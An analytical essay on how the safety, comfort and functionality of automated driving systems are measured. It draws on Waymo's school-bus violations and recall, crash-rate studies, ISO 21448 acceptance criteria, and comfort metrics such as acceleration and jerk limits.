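Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The fault came from the interaction between the new prediction method and the existing features, so an engineer testing either alone could easily have missed it.

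Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, so a count of injury crashes would not have revealed it. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a memo of 20 November in which the district's lawyer counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. All five violations apparently happened on or before 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software, which weakens them as evidence against the fix. But on 1 December, another Waymo car passed a bus that had been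 flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police chief called this "an unequivocal violation of State Law".

Waymo refused to suspend service, but on 2 December it decided to issue a recall, the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. Before making the decision, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company's chief safety officer cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians when announcing the decision. A Waymo product director told ABC News, in remarks carried by Good Morning America, that he did not think people should expect perfection.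 The district's assistant police chief told the same reporters that the cars should stay off the road until Waymo had fixed the problem. Neither really answered the other, because the director was defending Waymo's record while the police officer was applying a rule.

More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

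The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the immediate failure was a false assumption in what Jackson's notation calls E. The software relied on the assistant to answer correctly, and the assistant did not. Waymo described a different failure in its recall report, so correcting this one would not necessarily prevent that one. Both failures produce the same illegal act, and only examining the individual cases shows that they need different remedies.

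Five human drivers also passed that bus. By mid-January, the district had recorded 24 Waymo violations in the school year and had issued more than 7,000 to drivers of all kinds, so Waymo accounted for about one in 290. Without knowing how many stopped buses each group met, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers at stopping. The district's police said that about 98% of the people they cited did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo's repeat violations with that figure treats the whole fleet as one driver, which is fair in that all its cars run the same software and should all benefit from a correction, but the fleet meets more buses than any single human driver does.

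NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, and to provide video of each incident and explain the decisions behind each potential violation. NHTSA wanted to know the rate of violations and to judge individual incidents. It needed a rule about school buses to know which drives to ask about.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported a further violation on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The district's published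 dates suggest the opposite, with 19 violations by mid-November and only a handful afterwards, so NHTSA is evidently using a different list of incidents. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, which is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if it is caught on camera.

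### A separate metric for each duty

A defender of aggregate metrics has an obvious reply, which is to measure the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass and set a limit on it:

(buses passed illegally) / (stopped buses met) ≤ q

This would immediately distinguish the two imaginary fleets. Waymo's experience also supports it, because its engineers found the fault by studying a rate of this kind.

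But before anyone can calculate this share, they must decide what counts as passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA had to define this in its information request, and its definition covers passing a bus that is loading or unloading children, is finishing doing so, has its stop arm extended for any reason, or shows signs of preparing to load, such as a stop arm beginning to move. This definition is a rule for judging single drives, so it is part of a specification. The limit q adds only how often a fleet may break that rule. The problem of borderline cases also returns, because people may disagree about when a bus has begun preparing to load.

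Other duties are much harder to define. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution. To turn this duty into a metric, somebody would have to define appropriate caution, perhaps as a maximum speed for passing double-parked cars when children are nearby. The crash rate counts one injury crash whether the car was careful or reckless.

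Duties can also conflict. Keeping out of a bus's way and staying stopped while it loads are both sensible, but Waymo's cars wrongly put the first ahead of the second until the company reversed the order. A developer who adds metrics one at a time will need to set many such priorities, and will end up writing a good part of the specification that the metrics were meant to replace.

The list would also tend to grow after incidents. In 2026, Waymo issued one recall over flooded roads (FOX Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*) and another after its cars drove through motorway construction zones at speed. Each recall suggests a metric that would have been useful earlier. NHTSA now plans to define and test certain competencies itself, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A developer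 can also track the overall crash rate to catch problems the list omits, but the rate won't reflect breaches of duty that can happen hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

Narrow metrics also take longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet passes fewer than 1 stopped bus in 1,000, its operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. For the imaginary fleets, which meet one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, or 15 weeks at the pace of Waymo's fleet in late 2025. The operator could have to start counting again with each new software release. Testing against a written rule is much quicker, but the results can mislead. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

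Finally, someone has to choose q, the permitted rate of violations. Setting it to zero would restore the original rule, which no developer can promise to obey every time. If a regulator set it at 1 in 1,000, a fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a year could pass ten of them and still meet the target, although the Austin police would presumably send its owner ten citations.

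## Safety measured as a rate of harm

Most safety targets for an ADS are based on the number of injuries rather than the number of times a fleet breaks a rule, such as by passing stopped school buses. These targets don't require anyone to define a breach, but developers and regulators have to agree on what harm to count, how serious it must be, what to divide the count by and what to compare the resulting rate with.

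### What goes into a safety target

ISO 21448 takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition covers injury and damage to people's health but excludes damage to property. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a target rate of harm also needs a cut-off for severity.

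Waymo publishes its crash rates at several cut-offs: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and "serious injury or worse", meaning the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A low cut-off includes trivial events. Of the collisions Waymo reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed neither party's speed by as much as 1 mph. A very high cut-off leaves very few events to count. The serious-injury category also has to include deaths, because otherwise a more lethal car could have a lower serious-injury rate.

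Exposure is usually measured in miles, but the rate also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The operator of an ADS fleet counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 does better than human drivers, but would look worse if compared with 1.9.

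Safety engineers can also calculate an overall rate of harm from separate situations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes multiplying the frequency of each kind of situation in the ODD by the probability and severity of a crash in it, then adding up the products. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" acceptance criteria, which apply to all of a vehicle's driving, from criteria for particular scenarios.

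Acceptance criteria also come in different units. *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a general improvement on the present as examples, and notes that it is hard to compare a measured risk with all of them. At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has 2 deaths a year if it drives 200 million miles a year and 20 if it drives 2 billion. A cap on annual deaths therefore becomes stricter for each car as the fleet grows.

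### Grounds for a threshold

A developer who has chosen a harm and a baseline still needs a reason for where they set the threshold. ISO 21448 lists several acceptable grounds but does not choose among them.

Under a positive risk balance, the automated driving system (ADS) must do less harm than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that this criterion was attracting more attention, and that the drafters of the standard ISO 5083 were working from the 2017 recommendations of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. The UN and EU rules that *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines also use human driving as their baseline.

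A second criterion is that a new system must be at least as safe as the systems already in use. Engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It can be much stricter than a positive risk balance. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and an established driverless fleet has 1, a newcomer with 2 has a positive risk balance but fails GAMAB. Each safer system raises the standard for the next entrant, which improves safety but also favors the companies that entered first.

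The third main ground is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so developers must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost too much for what they achieve. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and PAS 1881, a British specification, both refer to ALARP. It sets no fixed number, so a fleet with an excellent average can still fail if a cheap software change would prevent a tenth of its crashes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, proposes using ALARP to decide when engineers may stop searching for dangerous situations, but adds that they still need better ways to estimate the remaining risk.

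These grounds require different evidence. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a positive risk balance requires an analysis of the risk reduction, GAMAB requires the criteria of comparable systems, and ALARP requires a study of which further measures are feasible. The paper also lists a fourth ground, minimal endogenous mortality, which limits the added risk of death relative to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

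The public may want more safety than any of these grounds requires. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research by Nees in which most people rated themselves as better than average drivers, so "safer than the average driver" did not impress them. It also cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people would accept only automated vehicles that were much safer than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, objects in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. His complaint is arithmetically fair, but passengers and pedestrians did not choose that record as a standard, and they may reasonably ask more of a company than of their neighbours.

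### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which this probability is 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

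A car safer than human drivers would often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a car exactly as safe as they are has a 5% chance of passing, as the tester intended. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. The tester can decide in advance to allow one death, but the required distance then rises to about 435 million miles.

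Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, such as how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. Their results for three kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence, were:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
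| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. It calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. The mathematics still holds, but the assumption of a 100-car fleet is outdated. A contributor to the SystemSafety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion calculated in December 2025 that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles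 a week, a pace at which 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But Waymo drives these miles on public streets with paying passengers, so the public is exposed to the risk before there is enough evidence to measure it.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to RAND's figure of 275 million. It still publishes no separate rate for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. RAND's figure would be enough only if nobody had died in any crash involving the cars, and only for a comparison with a national average that includes motorways and rural roads.

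The baseline can also change during the test. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A fleet that matched the 1994 rate would have been unacceptable by the 2013 standard.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test distance

Under ISO 21448, developers can convert an acceptance criterion for harm into a validation target, such as a distance the car must drive without some specified misbehaviour. The misbehaviour is more common than the harm, so testing for it takes less driving than measuring the rate of harm directly, which would require driving until enough people had been hurt.

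In the standard's example, the accepted rate of harm a is a product:

a = r · p₁ · p₂ · p₃

Here r is the tolerable rate of the misbehaviour, p₁ is the probability that it happens where it could hurt someone, p₂ is the probability that nobody then avoids the accident, and p₃ is the probability that the accident is severe enough to count. The developer solves for r. The car must then drive −ln(1 − c)/r without the misbehaviour, where c is the desired confidence. At 95% confidence, this is again about 3/r.

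In an example with invented numbers, an ADS sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the developer accepts one resulting injury crash per 10 million kilometres. Another vehicle is close behind in one in ten of these events, its driver fails to stop in time in one in ten of those cases, and one in five of the resulting collisions injures somebody. Needless braking therefore leads to an injury crash 0.2% of the time, so the car may brake needlessly once every 20,000 kilometres. Measuring needless braking instead of injury crashes shortens the test from 30 million kilometres to 60,000.

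Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, found three errors in the standard's example. The first is that p₃, the probability that a collision injures somebody, depends only on the failure to avoid an accident. It should also depend on the misbehaviour and the situation that led to that failure. A developer might set p₃ to one in five, based on ordinary rear-end collisions. If needless emergency stops happen mostly at motorway speed, and three in five of the resulting collisions injure somebody, the car can pass the test and still cause three times the accepted harm.

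The second error is that the formula accounts for only one kind of misbehaviour. Late braking and bad lane changes can also lead to rear-end injuries. If the developer gives each of three misbehaviours the full allowance, the total may again be three times too high.

The third is the assumption that field data can supply the probabilities regardless of the system. An ADS that mostly chooses motorway routes, or works only in traffic jams, will meet other vehicles at close range more or less often than the cars in the data, which changes p₁.

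Putze and colleagues replace the single product with a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition t, a misbehaviour b and a hazardous event v that can lead to the harm h:

P(h) ≤ Σ P(t) · P(b | t) · P(v | b, t) · P(h | v, b, t)

The sum is conservative because it may count some accidents twice. But each term needs its own evidence for the particular system, so estimating the probabilities takes up much of the effort saved by driving less. The sum also leaves out combinations that nobody has thought of, and engineers can't show that no such combinations exist on an open road.

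For emergency braking in driver-assistance systems, the standard avoids these probabilities by more strictly treating every needless stop as a crash. It compares the rate of needless braking directly with the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues, who analyse this version, note that a car fails if it brakes needlessly even once before completing the required distance. The developer must then modify the car and start again, because driving further in the hope of a better average would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car above the intended 5%.

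They then assessed ten ways of shortening such tests, including simulation, choosing routes with more hazards, and giving redundant sensors separate targets. Every approach had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but the supplier Continental, which funded the work, would have saved money if they had found an adequate substitute.

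### An outside count of driverless crashes

The most useful outside study of crash rates is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The study had to deal with mismatched records, because companies must report even minor ADS crashes to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police.

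The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off or without a real crash. That left 736 crashes. They read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash that deployed an airbag counted, but one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene did not.

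Only 22% of the crashes qualified. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them driverless. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

A count of 64 crashes is subject to chance. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance is about 49 to 82 crashes. Waymo's true rate could therefore be roughly 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate.

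The larger uncertainty is in the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if they had counted 203 crashes instead of 64. Even if they missed as many as they counted, Waymo's rate would be 2.56, still 37% below the human rate. Their method may also favour human drivers, because people don't report around half of their crashes, including many they were supposed to report.

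Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate on average, but the difference varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A city considering a licence would be unwise to assume that it will get the average reduction.

IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage. The data set includes 50 crashes involving Cruise, a rival operator, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few for the distance driven. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

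### Waymo's figures to June 2026

In late September 2026, Waymo updated its own comparison to cover 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human baseline of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. That is about 182 crashes where the baseline predicts 1,023. Allowing for chance variation, the reduction could be between about 79% and 85%.

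The reduction is 95% for crashes that cause serious injury or worse. The published figures imply 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58. Because the count is so small, the interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

In Waymo's breakdown by type of crash, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the baseline predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of their total, where the baseline predicts 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. So in most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car.

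A journalist's review of individual crashes supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes and judged that Waymo was most clearly at fault in one where a wheel came off. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, and counts every crash in which its car was in contact with another party while travelling. Counting crashes this way makes the rate harder to manipulate, but also makes it depend partly on how well other people drive.

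IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which agrees closely with the other study's injury result. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's reports to NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo supplies.

### Choosing the human drivers

Waymo's rates vary much less between cities than the baselines do:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
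| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction here and one of the smallest in the IIHS study. The studies cover different years and count different crashes, which may explain part of the gap. Waymo also adjusts each baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. The adjustment is sensible, because a taxi that works downtown should not be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs, but it gives the people who construct the baseline a lot of influence over the result.

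Waymo also raises the human baseline to account for unreported crashes, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the baseline would be 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Airbag deployments provide a check on the result because they also fell by 82%, and Waymo does not correct them for underreporting.

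An injury rate can fall just because a driverless car is sometimes empty, so there may be fewer people in it to hurt. Counting airbag deployments also helps with this objection, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The baseline includes people who drive drunk or while looking at their phones. Some would prefer to compare with an alert, sober driver, as Waymo does when it tests collision avoidance. Waymo does not publish a crash rate on that basis because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The choice of baseline could matter a lot for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing those crashes lowered the death rate by the same share and left the mileage unchanged, the baseline would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and RAND's figure of 275 million miles would rise to roughly 466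 million. For injuries, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below the baseline if the baseline were halved.

Newer cars are another demanding baseline. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the comparison cars explains little of the difference.

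The mix of roads in the data limits where the result applies. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its cities has much snow. It also does not correct for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This is no reason to doubt the safety record on those roads, but the record can't be extended to roads such as mountain passes in winter.

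Insurers cannot determine what a crash will cost from crash rates alone. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, wants claims data on causes and repair costs, as well as on the frequency and severity of losses, before its members price automated miles differently.

### Who bears the remaining risk

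Total harm can fall while some people face more risk. Suppose a new fleet cuts injuries to people in cars from 100 to 50 a year but raises injuries to pedestrians from 10 to 20. The total falls from 110 to 70, which satisfies a positive risk balance, even though the risk to pedestrians doubles.

ISO 21448, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". This limits how far one group's safety can be traded for another's, but the developer still has to decide what is unreasonable. *Risk Management Core* notes that Germany's ethics commission also discussed how to weigh different kinds of risk against each other.

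Waymo's figures show no such trade between the groups they list. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against the 93 expected from the baseline, 9 with cyclists against 65, and 8 with motorcyclists against 43. However, these broad categories do not separate children from adults or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. A fault that affected only a small group might not show in a total of 7, just as the illegal school-bus passes did not show when nobody was hit.

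### Miles driven with old software

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases and several generations of hardware, but a passenger today rides with only the latest. Waymo pools the miles because smaller samples give less certain results, and researchers have long combined different versions of emergency braking in the same way. The pooled data can show whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but not whether the next release is safe, which Waymo assesses through separate tests and a safety case.

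Two of Waymo's updates give a rough idea of whether its record has changed. In the data to December 2025, the types of injury crash that Waymo lists total 111, against a baseline of 645, a reduction of 83%. In the data to June 2026, they total 167, against 989. The difference is 56 crashes in the first half of 2026, against a baseline of 344, a reduction of 84%. The subtraction is approximate because Waymo sometimes revises its methods, but including the older miles does not seem to make the newer software look safer than it is.

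A single release is much harder to judge. In six weeks at 4 million miles a week, a fleet with Waymo's average rate would have about 16 injury crashes. That count is compatible with a true rate from 0.38 to 1.08 per million miles. The operator could be confident that the release was far safer than human drivers, but could easily miss that it was 50% worse than the previous release. The expected number of serious injuries over the six weeks is less than one.

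### Close approaches in place of crashes

When developers can't wait for enough injury data, they use leading indicators, measures such as close approaches or hard braking that are meant to predict harm. The idea is older than automated driving. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) traces its popularity to work at General Motors in 1968.

Estimating a rate of close approaches takes far less driving than estimating a rate of injury crashes. By RAND's formulas, estimating either rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. That means 143 million miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but only 96,000 miles if the cars have one close approach every 1,000 miles.

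Time to collision is the best-known indicator, and the draft EU rule on lane changes relied on it. Westhofen and colleagues consider it a good measure for one vehicle following another, which is why emergency braking systems use it. Even there, it is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, so it does not reflect the danger of their being close together.

The usual time-to-collision calculation often fails at junctions. It treats each vehicle as a point moving at constant speed and determines whether the two will be in the same place at the same moment. If a car turning left clears the lane 0.3 seconds before an oncoming van arrives, the points never meet and the time to collision is again infinite. Developers can improve the calculation by giving the vehicles their real size or predicting several possible paths for each. They can also measure the interval between one vehicle leaving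 the shared space and the other entering it, which here is 0.3 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures at urban junctions, because no single one covers every kind of danger.

Detecting a close approach is only half of the problem. To predict crashes, a developer also needs to know what fraction of close approaches end in one:

crash rate = rate of close approaches × probability that a close approach becomes a crash

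Researchers can use data on human traffic from places with many crashes to estimate the probability that a close approach becomes a crash, but that probability depends on how people react. An ADS that responds in a fraction of a second might follow more closely than a person at no greater risk. Another might keep generous gaps from everything it detects but hit a rare object it fails to detect, so it would have few close approaches on record before the crash. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* gives a similar reason why data from human driving may not fit automated vehicles.

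Extreme value analysis is meant to avoid relying on the human probability. Researchers fit a curve to the closest approaches the ADS has recorded and extend it to the point of contact. This assumes that crashes are closer versions of near misses, which is plausible for a misjudged gap in traffic but much less so for a pedestrian whom the perception system never detected. Betschinske and colleagues judge that the method has a clear mathematical basis, but that the threats to its validity range from minor to serious depending on how it is applied.

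Leading indicators are most useful for finding problems and comparing similar versions of the same software. A sudden rise in hard braking after an update is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many injuries to expect from it. No agreed factor exists for converting an automated fleet's close approaches into crashes. Large fleets now have enough injury crashes to start testing such a factor for injuries, but testing one for deaths would require about as many miles of driving as the indicator was meant to make unnecessary.

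## Measuring comfort and functionality

Hard braking is a leading indicator of crashes, but even when passengers are in no danger, it can spill their coffee, make them feel ill or put them off taking another ride. Developers therefore measure comfort separately from safety. They also measure functionality, which is whether the vehicle does its job, such as completing trips without stalling or needing help. Every drive produces data on both, so developers don't need years to collect enough. Deciding what counts as a good value is harder, and a car that stands still can score well on several of the usual measures.

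### Acceleration and jerk

Most comfort measures are based on acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) sets typical limits for a benchmark that tests planners in simulation. The benchmark counts a violation whenever acceleration along or across the road exceeds 3 m/s² or jerk exceeds 5 m/s³.

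Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake and reaches a deceleration of 2 m/s² in half a second. The jerk is 2 / 0.5 = 4 m/s³, so the car stays within both limits. In an emergency stop, it might reach 8 m/s² in 0.2 seconds. The jerk is then 40 m/s³, eight times the limit, and the deceleration is also far above its limit. But if a pedestrian has just stepped out 20 metres ahead, the emergency stop is the right choice. It stops the car in about 13 metres, whereas a car braking gently would still be travelling at about 40 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

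The cost of that stop depends on how the benchmark adds up violations. Distelzweig and colleagues check the car every tenth of a second and can count up to three violations each time. The comfort score is

S = 1 − V / (3T)

where V is the number of violations and T the number of checks. In a 20-second drive, the emergency stop causes about 20 violations out of a possible 600, and the score is 0.97. Under the rules of nuPlan, an older benchmark, a single violation at any moment fails the whole drive, so the score is 0. Bench2Drive, a newer one, divides the drive into one-second segments. The stop spoils two or three of the 20, which leaves a score of 0.85 or 0.9. The passenger's experience is the same in all three cases.

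### What passengers feel

Few of these limits come from asking passengers. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023), de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues point out that ISO 22179, an older cruise-control standard, gives no empirical grounds for its limits on acceleration and jerk. They put 23 people in a driving simulator on a moving platform and gave each 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. The participants kept their eyes closed and rated the discomfort of each push with a number. Afterwards they said which numbers matched seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

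The researchers then estimated the highest peak acceleration that would earn each label:

| Label | Forwards (m/s²) | Backwards, as in braking (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything higher was "terrible". The braking at 2 m/s² that passed the benchmark's limits is therefore "very bad", and a car could brake 50% harder without violating them. The participants were probably stricter than ordinary passengers, because they couldn't see a red light coming, and several said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. They were also mostly young university staff and students. Even so, a limit of 3 m/s² seems better suited to identifying rough driving than to measuring comfort.

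Jerk mattered much less than acceleration. In the model the researchers fitted to everyone's ratings, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration worsened the rating by 2.3 steps on the seven-step scale, while an extra 10 m/s³ of jerk improved it by half a step. Individually, 12 people preferred higher jerk, six disliked it and five showed no clear effect.

The experiment could not separate jerk from duration, though. For a push shaped like a sine wave, with peak acceleration A and duration T, the peak jerk is

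J = 2πA / T

so at the same acceleration a higher jerk means a shorter push. At 1.1 m/s², raising the jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ cuts the duration from 0.86 to 0.46 seconds, and some participants said the briefest pushes hardly bothered them. An emergency stop combines high jerk with a long deceleration, and 40 m/s³ is far beyond the range they tested. A limit on jerk may still be sensible, but this study gives no reason to put it at 5 m/s³. Others have chosen very different values. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving*, a study of roundabouts, takes less than 1 m/s³ as comfortable, and by that standard even the gentle stop is four times too abrupt.

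### Averages over a whole ride

According to Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, engineers commonly measure the comfort of automated vehicles with ISO 2631, the international standard on human exposure to vibration. For vibration, they filter the recorded acceleration to give some frequencies more weight than others, and then take the root mean square over the ride:

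a_rms = √( (1/T) ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

Here a_w is the filtered acceleration and T is the length of the ride. This average works for a continuous rumble, but a single unpleasant stop barely affects it over a long ride. Ignoring the filter, seven seconds of braking at 2 m/s² in an otherwise perfectly smooth 20-minute trip gives an average of only 0.15 m/s².

In the simulator experiment, this vibration model explained a median of 24% of the variation in a participant's ratings. The researchers' own models explained 75%, but they had an advantage because they used several variables fitted to the same ratings. The standard's separate model for shocks, which is based on peaks, is a better comparison because it explained 61% with a single variable. De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the vibration model is unsuitable for this kind of motion. ISO 2631 states that people may find the same vibration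 unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

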